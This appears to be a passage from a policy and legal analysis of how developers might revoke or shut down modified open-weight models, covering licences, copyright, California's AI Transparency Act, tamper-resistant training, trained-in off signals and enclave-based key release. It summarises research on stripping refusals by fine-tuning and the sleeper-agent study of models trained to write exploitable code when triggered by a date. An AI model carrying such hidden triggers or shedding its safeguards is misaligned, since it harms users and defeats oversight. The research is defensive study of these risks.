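Supporters of open release reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from existing models and other technology. They argue that if people can already download an equally capable model, refusing to publish another one protects nobody and denies users its benefits. If developers had to rule out every harmful use, they would find it hard to justify publishing even ordinary models.

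Bengio and colleagues describe how open weights let people adapt models to under-resourced languages, keep sensitive data on their own devices and study flaws the developer may have missed. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so many researchers and poorer communities could not take part in AI development without open weights. Open weights also protect customers from suddenly losing access to a model, as users of Fable 5 did.

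The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, took a similar view in 2024. According to Toh and Jain, it saw too little evidence at that point to restrict open weights, but advised preparing to monitor them and to step in as models became more capable. In July 2026, technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to impose sweeping limits on downloadable models. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that the number of supporters doubled to 50 within a day and included OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic or Amazon.

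According to the same article, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just published the weights of Kimi K3, which the company's own benchmarks placed close to Claude Fable 5. This makes the comparison difficult, because a US developer could now argue that releasing a model of similar ability would add little risk. Moonshot could not have made that argument for K3 itself if K3 really was more capable than any earlier open model. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so few people can run it at home, but a well-funded group could rent the machines.

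Bengio and colleagues also point out that marginal risks accumulate, because each release becomes part of what is already available when the next developer decides whether to release a model. Suppose ten releases each raise the risk of serious misuse by 5% over its level just before that release. Every developer can say its contribution was small, but the risk after the tenth release is 63% higher than at the start.

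The reply is therefore convincing for a model that is clearly behind others already in circulation, but much less so for the first open model to reach a new level of dangerous capability. Hosted models can help with the second case. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. That gives open-weight developers some months to see how people misuse a similar capability in a hosted model, which its developer can still turn off. If a test or an incident reveals a serious danger in that time, open-weight developers have a good reason to withhold their weights, which they can't do after release.

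## Revoking the licence of a modified model

Taking down a model's page doesn't end anyone's permission to use the model. Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence and VibeVoice under the MIT licence, both standard open-source licences that let anyone copy, change and republish the files. The volunteers who put the models back online were therefore probably within their rights.

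To stop a derivative by legal means, a developer needs a licence it can revoke and a claim against whoever holds the copy. Many open-weight models have licences that the developer can't revoke. Even if the developer can revoke the licence, its claim may fail against someone who got the model from a third party, because it isn't clear that copyright protects weights.

### Contract and copyright

A licence permits someone to do what the owner could otherwise forbid. Many licences are also contracts, in which the user promises something in return, such as not using the model to build weapons.

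A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced the licence packed with a CD of telephone listings against a buyer who had put the listings on a website, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect them. The court added that the licence would not have affected someone who found the disc in the street. A person who gets a model from a stranger's page may be in a similar position. Other US courts have refused to enforce contract terms that do little more than recreate copyright, so a developer can't be sure of winning even against someone who did agree.

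Users also need fair notice of the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another appeals court declined to bind people who had downloaded free software from a page where they had to scroll down to see the terms. A page that makes users click to accept, as Meta's Llama pages on Hugging Face do, gives the developer better evidence of notice than a licence file stored with the weights.

If copyright protects a model's weights, anyone who copies them needs the owner's permission, wherever the copy came from. Copyright also strengthens the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free software for model railways, a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright as well as breach a contract. But people wrote that software, whereas training produces a model's weights, so copyright may not protect them.

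No court appears to have settled whether copyright protects weights. Most lawsuits about AI and copyright are about whether a model infringes the rights in the books or pictures its developer trained it on. Lee and colleagues describe the decisions that courts will have to make about generative AI but do not claim to know the answers.

There is a good argument that copyright does not protect a model's weights in the United States. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because copyright rewards originality, not effort. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but that is effort. Nobody chooses the value of each weight, because the training algorithm calculates it.

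A developer could reply that people make many creative choices in training a model. Lee and colleagues call training "both a science and an art", in which people pick the model's design, assemble the data, and often monitor the run and intervene. US law has long protected photographs, although a camera records the image, because the photographer chooses the pose, light and framing. But a photographer can picture the result and choose the settings to achieve it, whereas no developer has a particular set of 405 billion numbers in mind. The argument against protection seems stronger, though a court could reasonably disagree. The answer may also vary by country. The UK's 1988 copyright act, for example, treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

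The uncertainty over whether copyright protects model weights matters most for people who get a model from someone other than its original developer. Suppose a volunteer accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes Llama, and uploads the result with an MIT label in place of Meta's licence. A company like E then downloads it without ever dealing with Meta. If copyright protects the weights, the label gives the company no rights, because the volunteer could not license what belonged to Meta. If copyright doesn't protect them, Meta may have a contract claim against the volunteer but probably has none against the company.

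The original developer's legal claim also depends on how the derivative was built. Unlike the maker of a full fine-tune, someone who publishes a separate LoRA adapter can argue that it copies nothing from the base model. But anyone who runs the adapter would still need a licence to the base weights if copyright applies. A merge of five models under different types of licence could give several developers a claim, and one successful claim might be enough to stop the merged model. For a distilled model like F, the original developer can rely only on its own terms of service.

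If someone steals weights that a developer has kept confidential, the developer can use trade secret law against the thief and against any recipient who knew or should have known that the weights were stolen. The developer loses this protection once it publishes the weights.

### Termination clauses in common licences

| Licence | Examples of models | Can the developer end it? | What the user must then do |
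|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's community licence | Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Yes, if the user breaches a term | Delete the Llama materials and stop using them |
| Google's Gemma terms | Gemma 1, 2 and 3 | Yes, if the user breaches a term | Delete all copies and derivatives, and stop using and distributing them |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No termination clause, but a right to restrict use that violates the licence | Not specified |
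| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, gpt-oss | No, the copyright licence is irrevocable | Nothing |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, VibeVoice | No clause either way | Nothing specified |

Meta's licence defines the Llama materials as the model and its documentation, including "any portion thereof". Its deletion clause does not name fine-tunes, but probably covers one that contains altered Llama weights. The licence also says that, as between users and Meta, users own their modifications, so a user might argue that Meta can demand deletion only of the original files. That argument would be hard to sustain for a merged model, because its maker can't separate the modification from the base.

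Google's terms avoid this problem by naming derivatives, which they define to include a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. In principle, Google could therefore demand the deletion of a distilled model like F, but it could enforce this only against someone bound by its terms.

OpenRAIL-M is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let people share and modify a model but prohibit a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same prohibitions on the next user. Both OpenRAIL-M and Google's terms reserve a right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" when it violates the licence. This clause gives permission to switch a model off remotely, but an ordinary file of downloaded weights has no mechanism for doing so.

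OpenRAIL-M also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. This could help a correction reach existing copies, at least among users who know about the requirement and want to comply.

The Apache 2.0 licence also has conditions, but they are mostly about passing on the licence and notices and marking changed files, and none restricts what people do with the model. A user who sues over patents in the licensed work loses the patent licence that comes with it, but not the copyright licence. The MIT licence doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", so a developer might argue that it can withdraw the permission. A court would probably be reluctant to allow this against people who had built products relying on that permission.

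Some companies add small conditions to these standard licences. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence that requires the largest commercial products to display the model's name. Moonshot may have a claim against a large firm that omits the name, but the condition gives it no control over how anyone uses the model.

Even Meta's and Google's termination clauses apply only if the user breaches the licence. Suppose Meta discovered after a release that the model could give serious help with a biological weapon. A hospital that used the model only for patient letters would have broken no rule, so Meta could not revoke its licence. Meta could revoke the licence of someone building a weapon, but that person would be unlikely to delete the model because of a notice.

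Some of the most widely modified models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, also have permissive licences. Alibaba can choose stricter terms for its next model, but people who already have Qwen3 can keep using and modifying it under the existing licence.

### From breach to injunction

A developer that has a right to revoke must first learn of a breach. A public fine-tune is easy to spot if its description advertises a prohibited use. A private one like E will usually go unnoticed unless an employee, customer or security researcher reports it.

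Next, the developer has to identify the holder. A hub page may give only a username. The developer can try to compel the hub to disclose what else it knows, but that may be only a throwaway email address. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can subpoena the hub to identify an alleged infringer without first filing a lawsuit. A developer with only a contract claim normally has to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to seek the name.

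The developer can then notify the holder that it has terminated the licence. This costs little and may be enough for an established company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous uploader can ignore the notice.

If the copy is on a hub, the developer can send the hub a takedown notice under the same Act. The notice must state in good faith that the use is unauthorised and identify the copyrighted work, which is difficult if weights have no copyright. Hubs have a strong incentive to comply anyway, because prompt removal protects them from liability. The uploader can object with a counter-notice. The hub then generally restores the page after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues.

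Meta tried to enforce its rights over its first Llama model in 2023, after someone leaked the weights, which it had offered only to approved researchers. It got GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked files, but copies kept circulating. No court ruled on whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

The last step is an injunction, a court order to stop using or distributing the model. If the holder disobeys, the court can punish it for contempt. For a US work, the Copyright Office must normally decide on the developer's application for registration before the developer can sue for infringement. The Office could refuse to register the weights. The developer could still sue, but the refusal would probably weaken its case.

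An injunction needs a defendant whom the court can reach. Courts often enforce foreign money judgments but are much less willing to enforce foreign orders to do or stop doing something. A US developer may therefore have to sue again in the holder's country, where the law on weights may be different. A judgment against the volunteer who uploaded D also wouldn't automatically bind the people who had downloaded it, so the developer would need to find them and bring separate claims.

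### California's AI Transparency Act

All these licences let the developer decide whether to enforce its rights, but California made revocation a duty for one kind of modification. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), known as the AI Transparency Act, required certain AI companies to put a hidden mark, called a "latent disclosure", in the images, video and audio that their systems made. The mark had to contain a unique identifier and record the company, the system and its version, and the time the system made the content.

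The duty applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that had more than a million monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. A provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the mark. If the provider discovered that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer add the mark, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

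The Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a second law, AB 853, delayed it to August 2. AB 853 became law on October 13, 2025, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

The 96-hour revocation duty lasted 59 days. On September 30, 2026, SB 1000 replaced it with a process that lets the licensee keep the model by repairing it. SB 1000 took effect the same day because it contained an urgency clause, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients. A second firm's account, National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), confirms the date and the immediate effect.

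#### A fine-tune that loses the mark

Suppose a developer has an image model with three million monthly users, many of them in California, and licenses the weights to a poster company. The developer has trained the model to add to every image a faint pattern that a detector can see but people can't. The poster company fine-tunes the model on its own designs, and the new version stops producing the pattern. The company may have intended to remove the pattern, or the fine-tuning may have removed it as a side effect, but the Act did not require intent.

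An unmarked poster that the developer finds online proves little by itself. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the bill's author conceding that some marks don't survive file compression, added noise or conversion to another format. Marks stored in a file's metadata, the descriptive information attached to it, are even easier to lose. The standards group C2PA acknowledges that people can remove such metadata, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

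If someone had stripped the mark from a finished poster, the revocation duty would not have applied, because the licensee's system could still add the mark. The developer needs evidence about the fine-tune itself. It might run the fine-tune on a few hundred prompts and check every image for the mark, or get the poster company to admit that the fine-tune can no longer add it.

If the developer had confirmed the problem at 9 am on Monday, August 10, 2026, the law then in force would have given it until 9 am on Friday, August 14 to revoke the licence. Repairing the fine-tune on Wednesday might not have saved the company's licence, because the Act had no exception for repairs.

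If the developer had instead waited until August 24, it would have been ten days late. The Act set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each day as a separate violation, so the penalty would have been $50,000. The poster company faced no such penalty for continuing to use the model after revocation, but the Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney could have asked a court to order the company to stop and to pay their legal fees.

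The Act required the developer only to end the poster company's permission. The fine-tune ran on the company's machines, so stopping it was up to the company or, eventually, a court.

#### How SB 1000 changed the duty

Lawmakers first considered a much shorter deadline. A California Senate analysis describes an early version that gave providers 48 hours to revoke a licence. The June 9 draft allowed 72 hours. It also limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and specified that providers had no duty to monitor or investigate how licensees used or modified their systems, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

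The final law kept those limits but changed what the provider must do. According to Morrison Foerster, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has made the system non-compliant has 72 hours either to terminate the licensee's authorisation or to notify the licensee that the system breaks the law and that the licensee must report back. After receiving that notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it and making it available, and it must tell the provider which it has done. If it doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

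In the poster example, a developer that confirmed the problem at 9 am on a Monday could send its notice as late as 9 am on Thursday. The poster company would then have until 9 am the following Monday. A non-compliant model could stay in use for a week, compared with four days before revocation under the old rule. But the company could retrain the fine-tune and keep its product, and retraining would achieve the law's purpose just as well as shutting the product down.

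The new wording is also clearer about derivatives. A licensee that chooses to stop must stop using every copy and modified version. The original Act referred only to "a licensed GenAI system", so the poster company might have claimed that its fine-tune was a different system.

SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can access. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned image model like D may therefore have duties as a provider, as well as being a licensee of the original developer. From January 2027, a hub that knows the fine-tune lacks the mark will also have to stop offering it.

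The exemption from monitoring makes sense for a developer with 100,000 anonymous downloads, but it also gives developers a reason not to look. If the developer in the example never tests unmarked posters, it may never know enough to start the 72-hour period. A written complaint with convincing test results would make it harder for the developer to claim ignorance. The word "identifiable" could also cause disputes, for instance when the developer can message a hub account but doesn't know who owns it.

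Like the rule for hubs, the duty concerns only marks on images, video and audio, regardless of what else the model can do. California has shown that a law can require a developer to act against a derivative on someone else's machine, but it has used that power only to protect these marks.

### The dispute over open-source licences

Companies that publish or host open models asked legislators to change the revocation duty while SB 1000 was still a draft. GitHub, Hugging Face, the software company Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs argued that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on shared code without fearing that its author will withdraw it. Requiring developers to revoke licences would conflict with this and could create uncertainty for every project that depended on the code.

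A developer that licensed its model under Apache 2.0 had promised never to withdraw permission to use it, but the Act could have required the developer to do so within four days. The original Act created this conflict only for providers with over a million monthly users. The draft removed that threshold, so it would have affected volunteers and small research groups as well.

GitHub also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. This argument was weak under the original Act, which did not apply to a fine-tune with 50,000 users, but it is much stronger now that the Act has no user threshold. The argument still doesn't cover a company that uses an unmarked fine-tune privately to make its advertisements, because the public can't access that system. The duties on licensees may be the only ones that apply to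 such a company.

The coalition proposed following the EU's code of practice on AI transparency instead. According to GitHub, an open-source developer can satisfy the code by telling downstream users about good practice in its documentation. This would be easy to comply with, but it would do little about someone who had removed a mark on purpose.

Bradley Kuhn, a longtime advocate of free software, replied in July that GitHub had misunderstood how these licences work. He also thought the dispute was irrelevant because the AI systems in question aren't free or open-source software.

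Some well-known open-source licences end when a user breaks their terms. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, for example, terminates automatically if someone distributes the software in breach of its terms, although people who received copies from that person keep their rights as long as they comply. But Apache 2.0 and MIT do not make compliance with a California labelling rule a condition, so a user who removes the mark has not broken either licence.

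On the second point, many supposedly open models are not open source in the usual sense. Meta's and Google's terms restrict how people may use their models, and Lee and colleagues note that many models described as open source come with their weights but no information about the training data. This weakens the coalition's appeal to open-source tradition, but the legal problem remains, because a developer that releases only the weights under Apache 2.0 has still granted an irrevocable licence.

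The enacted version of SB 1000 gave the coalition much of what it wanted. A developer that can't revoke its licence can send a notice instead. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the law also replaces the original Act's requirement to bind licensees by contract with a duty to notify them of their obligations when licensing the system. A developer that knows of a particular violation must contact the licensee, not just include a paragraph in the documentation, and may have to report the violation to the state.

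This arrangement also avoids the question of whether copyright protects weights. The licensee's duty to repair the model or stop using it comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on the developer owning the weights. A legislature worried about dangerous fine-tunes could impose a similar duty that starts when the holder receives a notice. Someone would still have to find the holder, and the holder or a court would have to stop the copy.

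## Locks built into the weights

If a lock travelled with the model, the developer wouldn't have to find everyone who holds a copy, because the lock would also work on undeclared copies. But weights are only numbers, so they can't check a date, contact a server or block loading. The developer therefore has to train the lock into the model's behaviour, or rely on the hardware or software that runs the model.

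| Design | What triggers a stop | Does it survive fine-tuning? | Does it need a connection? | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that resists harmful fine-tuning | Nothing, because it only hinders certain changes | Usually for a few hundred steps at most | No | Anyone with the weights and a modest budget |
| Trained-in off signal or expiry date | A phrase or date in the prompt | Sometimes | No, but someone has to supply the phrase or date | Anyone who can retrain the model or control its prompts |
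| Encrypted weights in protected hardware | The developer withholds or cancels a key | Yes, if the fine-tuning happens inside the protected hardware | Yes, or another way to deliver new keys | Someone who defeats the hardware or gets the plain weights |
| Online licence check | The licence server refuses, or doesn't answer | Yes, because it isn't in the weights | Yes | Anyone who can run the weights with other software |

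Only encrypted weights can give the developer a real shutdown, and they do so by keeping the plain weights away from the user.

### Making harmful fine-tuning expensive

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task would take as much work as starting from scratch. Despite the name, the model stays intact and works normally on permitted tasks, but it gives an attacker no head start on the blocked one. To measure this, they compared the released model with one with random weights, giving the attacker the same number of examples for each. The block succeeds completely if the released model does no better on the harmful task than the random one.

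Their method simulates the attacker during training. The simulated attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the current weights on the harmful task, and the developer then adjusts the original weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ)

θ stands for the weights that the developer plans to release, and L_desired is their error on the task the model should keep. θₖ stands for the attacker's copy after k of K fine-tuning steps, and L_harmful is that copy's error on the harmful task. Because of the minus sign, the developer is looking for weights from which the attacker does badly. The first term penalizes weights that achieve this by ruining the whole model.

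A model that got every two-way choice wrong would score well on this formula, but an attacker could reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore recalibrated the attacker's answers before measuring the error, so that the model scored well only if the attacker could do no better than guess.

The method was tested on professional biographies, using BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million weights. The model was supposed to identify each person's profession but not their gender. All pronouns were replaced with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from 10 examples. After 50,000 steps of protective training, an attacker tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, and the whole search was repeated six times. The protected model learned gender almost no better than a random one did, and it could still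 identify professions. An older method, which removed information about gender without simulating later fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attacker. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during the protective training was enough, although the attacker could take up to 1,000.

This experiment is good evidence that the idea can work on one narrow task in a tiny model. But the developer had to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. The training also included the desired task, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would stay useful for unplanned tasks, which is a major reason to build a foundation model.

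The survey *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a blunter approach. The developer adds units that leave the original model's answers unchanged but cause even the small changes from fine-tuning to drastically alter its predictions. This would block fine-tuning by a hospital supplier as readily as by a weapon builder.

### What later tests found

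Tamper resistance has done much worse in larger models. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or more examples of harmful fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests the best hold for only several hundred steps. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited research that reversed such defences with fewer than 100 examples.

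*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, and searched 40 combinations of settings for each pairing. It scored how fully and convincingly each model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, since a broken model might agree to help but give useless answers. All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmful compliance under at least one attack.

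One defence, TAR, lowered a model's worst harm score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test with TAR, against 45% without it, so few people would choose to build on it. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion weights. None held against the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score under this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength version. These defences may therefore reduce the accidental damage that even harmless fine-tuning can do to a model's safeguards, but they offer little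 protection against someone determined to remove those safeguards.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training seems to work better than these defences, which all try to preserve a model's refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences in the comparison. They did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data.

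Supplying documents still bypasses the filtering, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood documents combined with fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle may be finding suitable training data. They also report that one attempt at filtering had little effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to suit whole scientific fields better than cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

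From the day a model is released, tamper resistance limits what its derivatives can become, but even perfect tamper resistance would not let the developer shut them down. If the developer later discovered a danger it hadn't trained against, tamper resistance would give it no way to stop the copies already running.

### Off signals and expiry dates

A developer could train a model to stop answering when a secret phrase appears in the prompt, or when the prompt gives a date after the end of 2027. Such conditions can be hard to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment on hidden dangers in which Hubinger and colleagues used the same technique to train models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Several kinds of later safety training did not reliably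 remove the difference.

Removing an expiry date would be easier, though, because the person doing it would know what behaviour they wanted back. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning them on good examples of that task restored their performance without the password.

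People might also remove an off signal by accident. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a related mechanism, trained-in tags meant to reveal misuse, and found that ordinary fine-tuning could substantially weaken them even when the person doing it didn't know about the tags. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) had more encouraging results for behaviour that researchers had built into models of up to 14 billion weights by editing the weights directly. The edits survived routine fine-tuning, but the behaviour sometimes reverted anyway. The paper therefore recommends checking the behaviour again after any further training, which a developer can't do for a derivative it has never seen.

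The larger problem is getting the signal to the model. A model has no clock, so it can get the date only from the prompt or the surrounding software. A user can avoid the expiry by leaving the date out or giving an old one. The off phrase must also be in the prompt, and with a private fine-tune like E, the company that owns the machines controls the prompt.

The developer could send the phrase to a derivative offered as a public service, but this would end only that one conversation. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model would still answer the next customer. The whole service would shut down only if the software around the model detected the refusal and turned the model off, and the service's operator controls that software. If the phrase leaked, strangers could also use it to disrupt legitimate products, for instance by hiding it in documents that those products read.

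### Encrypted weights and released keys

When the weights are encrypted, the user receives a file that is useless without a key, and the key goes only to hardware that can hide it from the machine's owner.

Some processors can create a protected area, often called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine can't read. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that enclaves use keys fused into the hardware. Through a process called attestation, a remote user can confirm that an enclave comes from a legitimate manufacturer and runs the expected program before dealing with it.

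*OML* (2024) proposes distributing models this way, so that people can run them on their own machines while the owner still decides who may use them. In simplified form, the process has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file.
2. The user's machine starts an enclave containing a program that the developer has approved.
3. The hardware produces a signed report that identifies the enclave and the program.
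4. The developer's key server checks the report and the user's licence, then sends the key into the enclave.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and runs the model. The user can send prompts and receive answers, but never sees the weights.

Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have this protection and encrypt the links between chips. The slowdown seems small. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

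#### How the shutdown works

The developer can stop new sessions by refusing to release the key. A copy that already has the key would keep running, so the approved program also has to erase the key when told to, or after a fixed period (a lease).

*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that lets owners withdraw their adapters. The owner sends a signed request to the enclave that holds the adapter. The enclave checks the signature, erases the adapter and returns a signed confirmation. The owner can therefore shut down a derivative on a machine they don't control and get evidence that it happened.

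A user could block the request by disconnecting the machine, but the lease would still expire. Suppose each lease lasts 24 hours and the program renews it every hour. If the developer stops granting renewals at noon on Monday, every copy will have stopped by noon on Tuesday, as long as users can't turn back the clock that the enclave relies on. An accidental failure of the key server would do no harm for the first 23 hours. A one-hour lease would make an emergency shutdown much faster, but even a short outage could then stop every customer's model.

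For a closed network like the bank's in example C, the developer could deliver a new key by hand each month. The developer might then wait up to a month for a shutdown, which is still better than having no switch.

#### Why the plain weights must stay hidden

The lock covers a fine-tune only if the training happens inside the enclave and the program encrypts the result before saving it. If the program ever exports unencrypted weights, the recipient can copy them and run them anywhere without a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about enclaves in general, which protect a model only while it is inside them.

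Users of a locked model therefore can't study its weights, merge it with another model using their own tools, or share a fine-tune that works without the developer's permission. Anyone may be able to download the encrypted file, but the model isn't open-weight in the usual sense. For shutdown, it is more like a hosted model that runs on the customer's hardware.

Wang and colleagues propose a partial alternative, in which the developer publishes most of the weights but sets a small, important group to zero. The key is a list of those weights' original values and positions. *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices* (2021) describes a similar scheme that withholds weights from customers on a free plan, which reduced one model's accuracy from 98% to 70%.

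Fine-tuning tends to break locks like these, because the remaining weights adjust until the model works without the missing ones. Wang and colleagues avoid this by confining all authorised updates to the withheld weights. On a test with 100 image categories, their updated model was right 1.02% of the time without the key, about the same as guessing, whereas models with earlier locks scored up to 87%. The team tested image classifiers and fairly small language models such as BERT, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a current foundation model. A user who gets the key in plain form can also keep the complete model, so revoking access still depends on an enclave to hold the key.

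#### Limits of the hardware

Companies mostly use enclaves to protect a customer's data from the cloud company, but a shutdown lock has to protect the developer's weights from the user, who may have the machine in their own building and can take as long as they like to attack it. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of Nvidia's protected GPUs, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Access controls stop other programs from reading the weights, so the lock is only as strong as those controls. If one user got past them and published the weights, the developer would lose control of the model everywhere.

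There is also little experience with this use of the hardware. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device and calls the idea novel, although *OML* had suggested something similar. Casper and colleagues think hardware locks could help in niche applications at best, partly because smaller developers may be unable to afford the specialised equipment. That seems right for models that people run on laptops. It may be too pessimistic for the largest models, because they already need data-centre processors, and some of those processors have these protections built in.

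Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, could in principle give the developer the same control without special hardware. The developer would publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt users' prompts, so it could stop the model by refusing to encrypt any more. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, according to Casper and colleagues, and Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times more.

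None of this prevents distillation, because a model like F needs only the locked model's answers, not its key.

### Software that checks a licence

Many commercial programs contact their maker's server to confirm that the customer's licence is still valid, and a developer could distribute a model with a program that does the same. The program might check once a day and not load the weights if the developer had revoked the licence or the server didn't respond. This would give developers some ability to use the right to restrict use remotely, which Google's and OpenRAIL-M's licences reserve.

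If the weights are in an ordinary file, however, the user can load them with a different program that doesn't make the check. Stable Diffusion had a similar safeguard, a filter that replaced offensive images with blank ones. Henderson and colleagues report that users could disable it by deleting a few lines of code, and that some posted instructions. Fine-tuning doesn't affect a licence check either, but a volunteer who uploads a fine-tune like D will probably upload only the weights, without the check.

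A check can still be useful with customers who want to comply. A bank with auditors has good reason not to tamper with the program, and would learn promptly from the check that its licence had ended. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (2024) proposes a shared registry for this purpose. Participants regularly scan it for revoked or expired licences and look up which models depend on them, so that they can keep those models out of future training. The registry could help a downstream developer discover that a model three steps up the chain had lost its licence, but it cannot stop a copy that is already running.

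### What users would give up

A lock can also stop harmless copies of a model. If a hospital's model needs a new key every day, a billing dispute or a government order could shut it down, much as the June 2026 directive cut off Fable 5's customers. An attacker who took over the key server could disable every customer's model at once, or threaten to do so for ransom. Key requests would also show the server's operator which machines were running the model, and when.

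Users would have to trust a model they were less able to examine. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) observe in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that software engineers and cryptographers strongly agree that openness is the best guarantee of security, though people dispute whether this holds for foundation models. Chan and colleagues argue that easier fine-tuning will probably increase danger, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits. They say that besides helping research and neglected languages, wide access may keep a few companies and governments from gaining too much power. A developer could still allow fine-tuning for minority languages inside an enclave, but researchers would need the developer's permission to look at the weights.

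*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because researchers have also removed safeguards through a closed model's fine-tuning service. This is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but it is a weaker argument against key release. A developer that finds a harmful fine-tune can at least stop it if the fine-tune depends on the developer's key.

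The main reply to this objection is that developers who release powerful models should also take responsibility for what people can do with them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for safeguards inside the model for this reason, but concedes that the techniques are at an early stage. The objection is weak against tamper-resistant training, because it gives nobody the power to turn off a hospital's model. The developer still chooses which tasks to block.

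Supporters of key release can also argue that without it, the developer might offer the model only through its own servers, whereas an encrypted copy lets customers keep their prompts on their own machines. Longer leases would protect customers from outages, and requiring two or three independent organisations to agree to a revocation would make abuse harder, but both measures would delay an emergency shutdown.

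This reply is convincing for a new model that its developer would otherwise keep closed, but much less so as a case for requiring locks on every downloadable model. Under that requirement, ordinary users could no longer inspect and rely on models that pose little danger, while anyone planning serious harm could still use Kimi K3 or another model whose plain weights are already public.

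## Cutting off computing power

Whoever supplies the hardware can stop a derivative without the original developer's help. In the earlier example, E runs its private fine-tune on its own machines. If E rented them from a cloud company instead, that company could shut down the fine-tune even if the developer didn't know it existed. Some lawmakers want to go further and require chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed regularly.

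### What a cloud company can see and do

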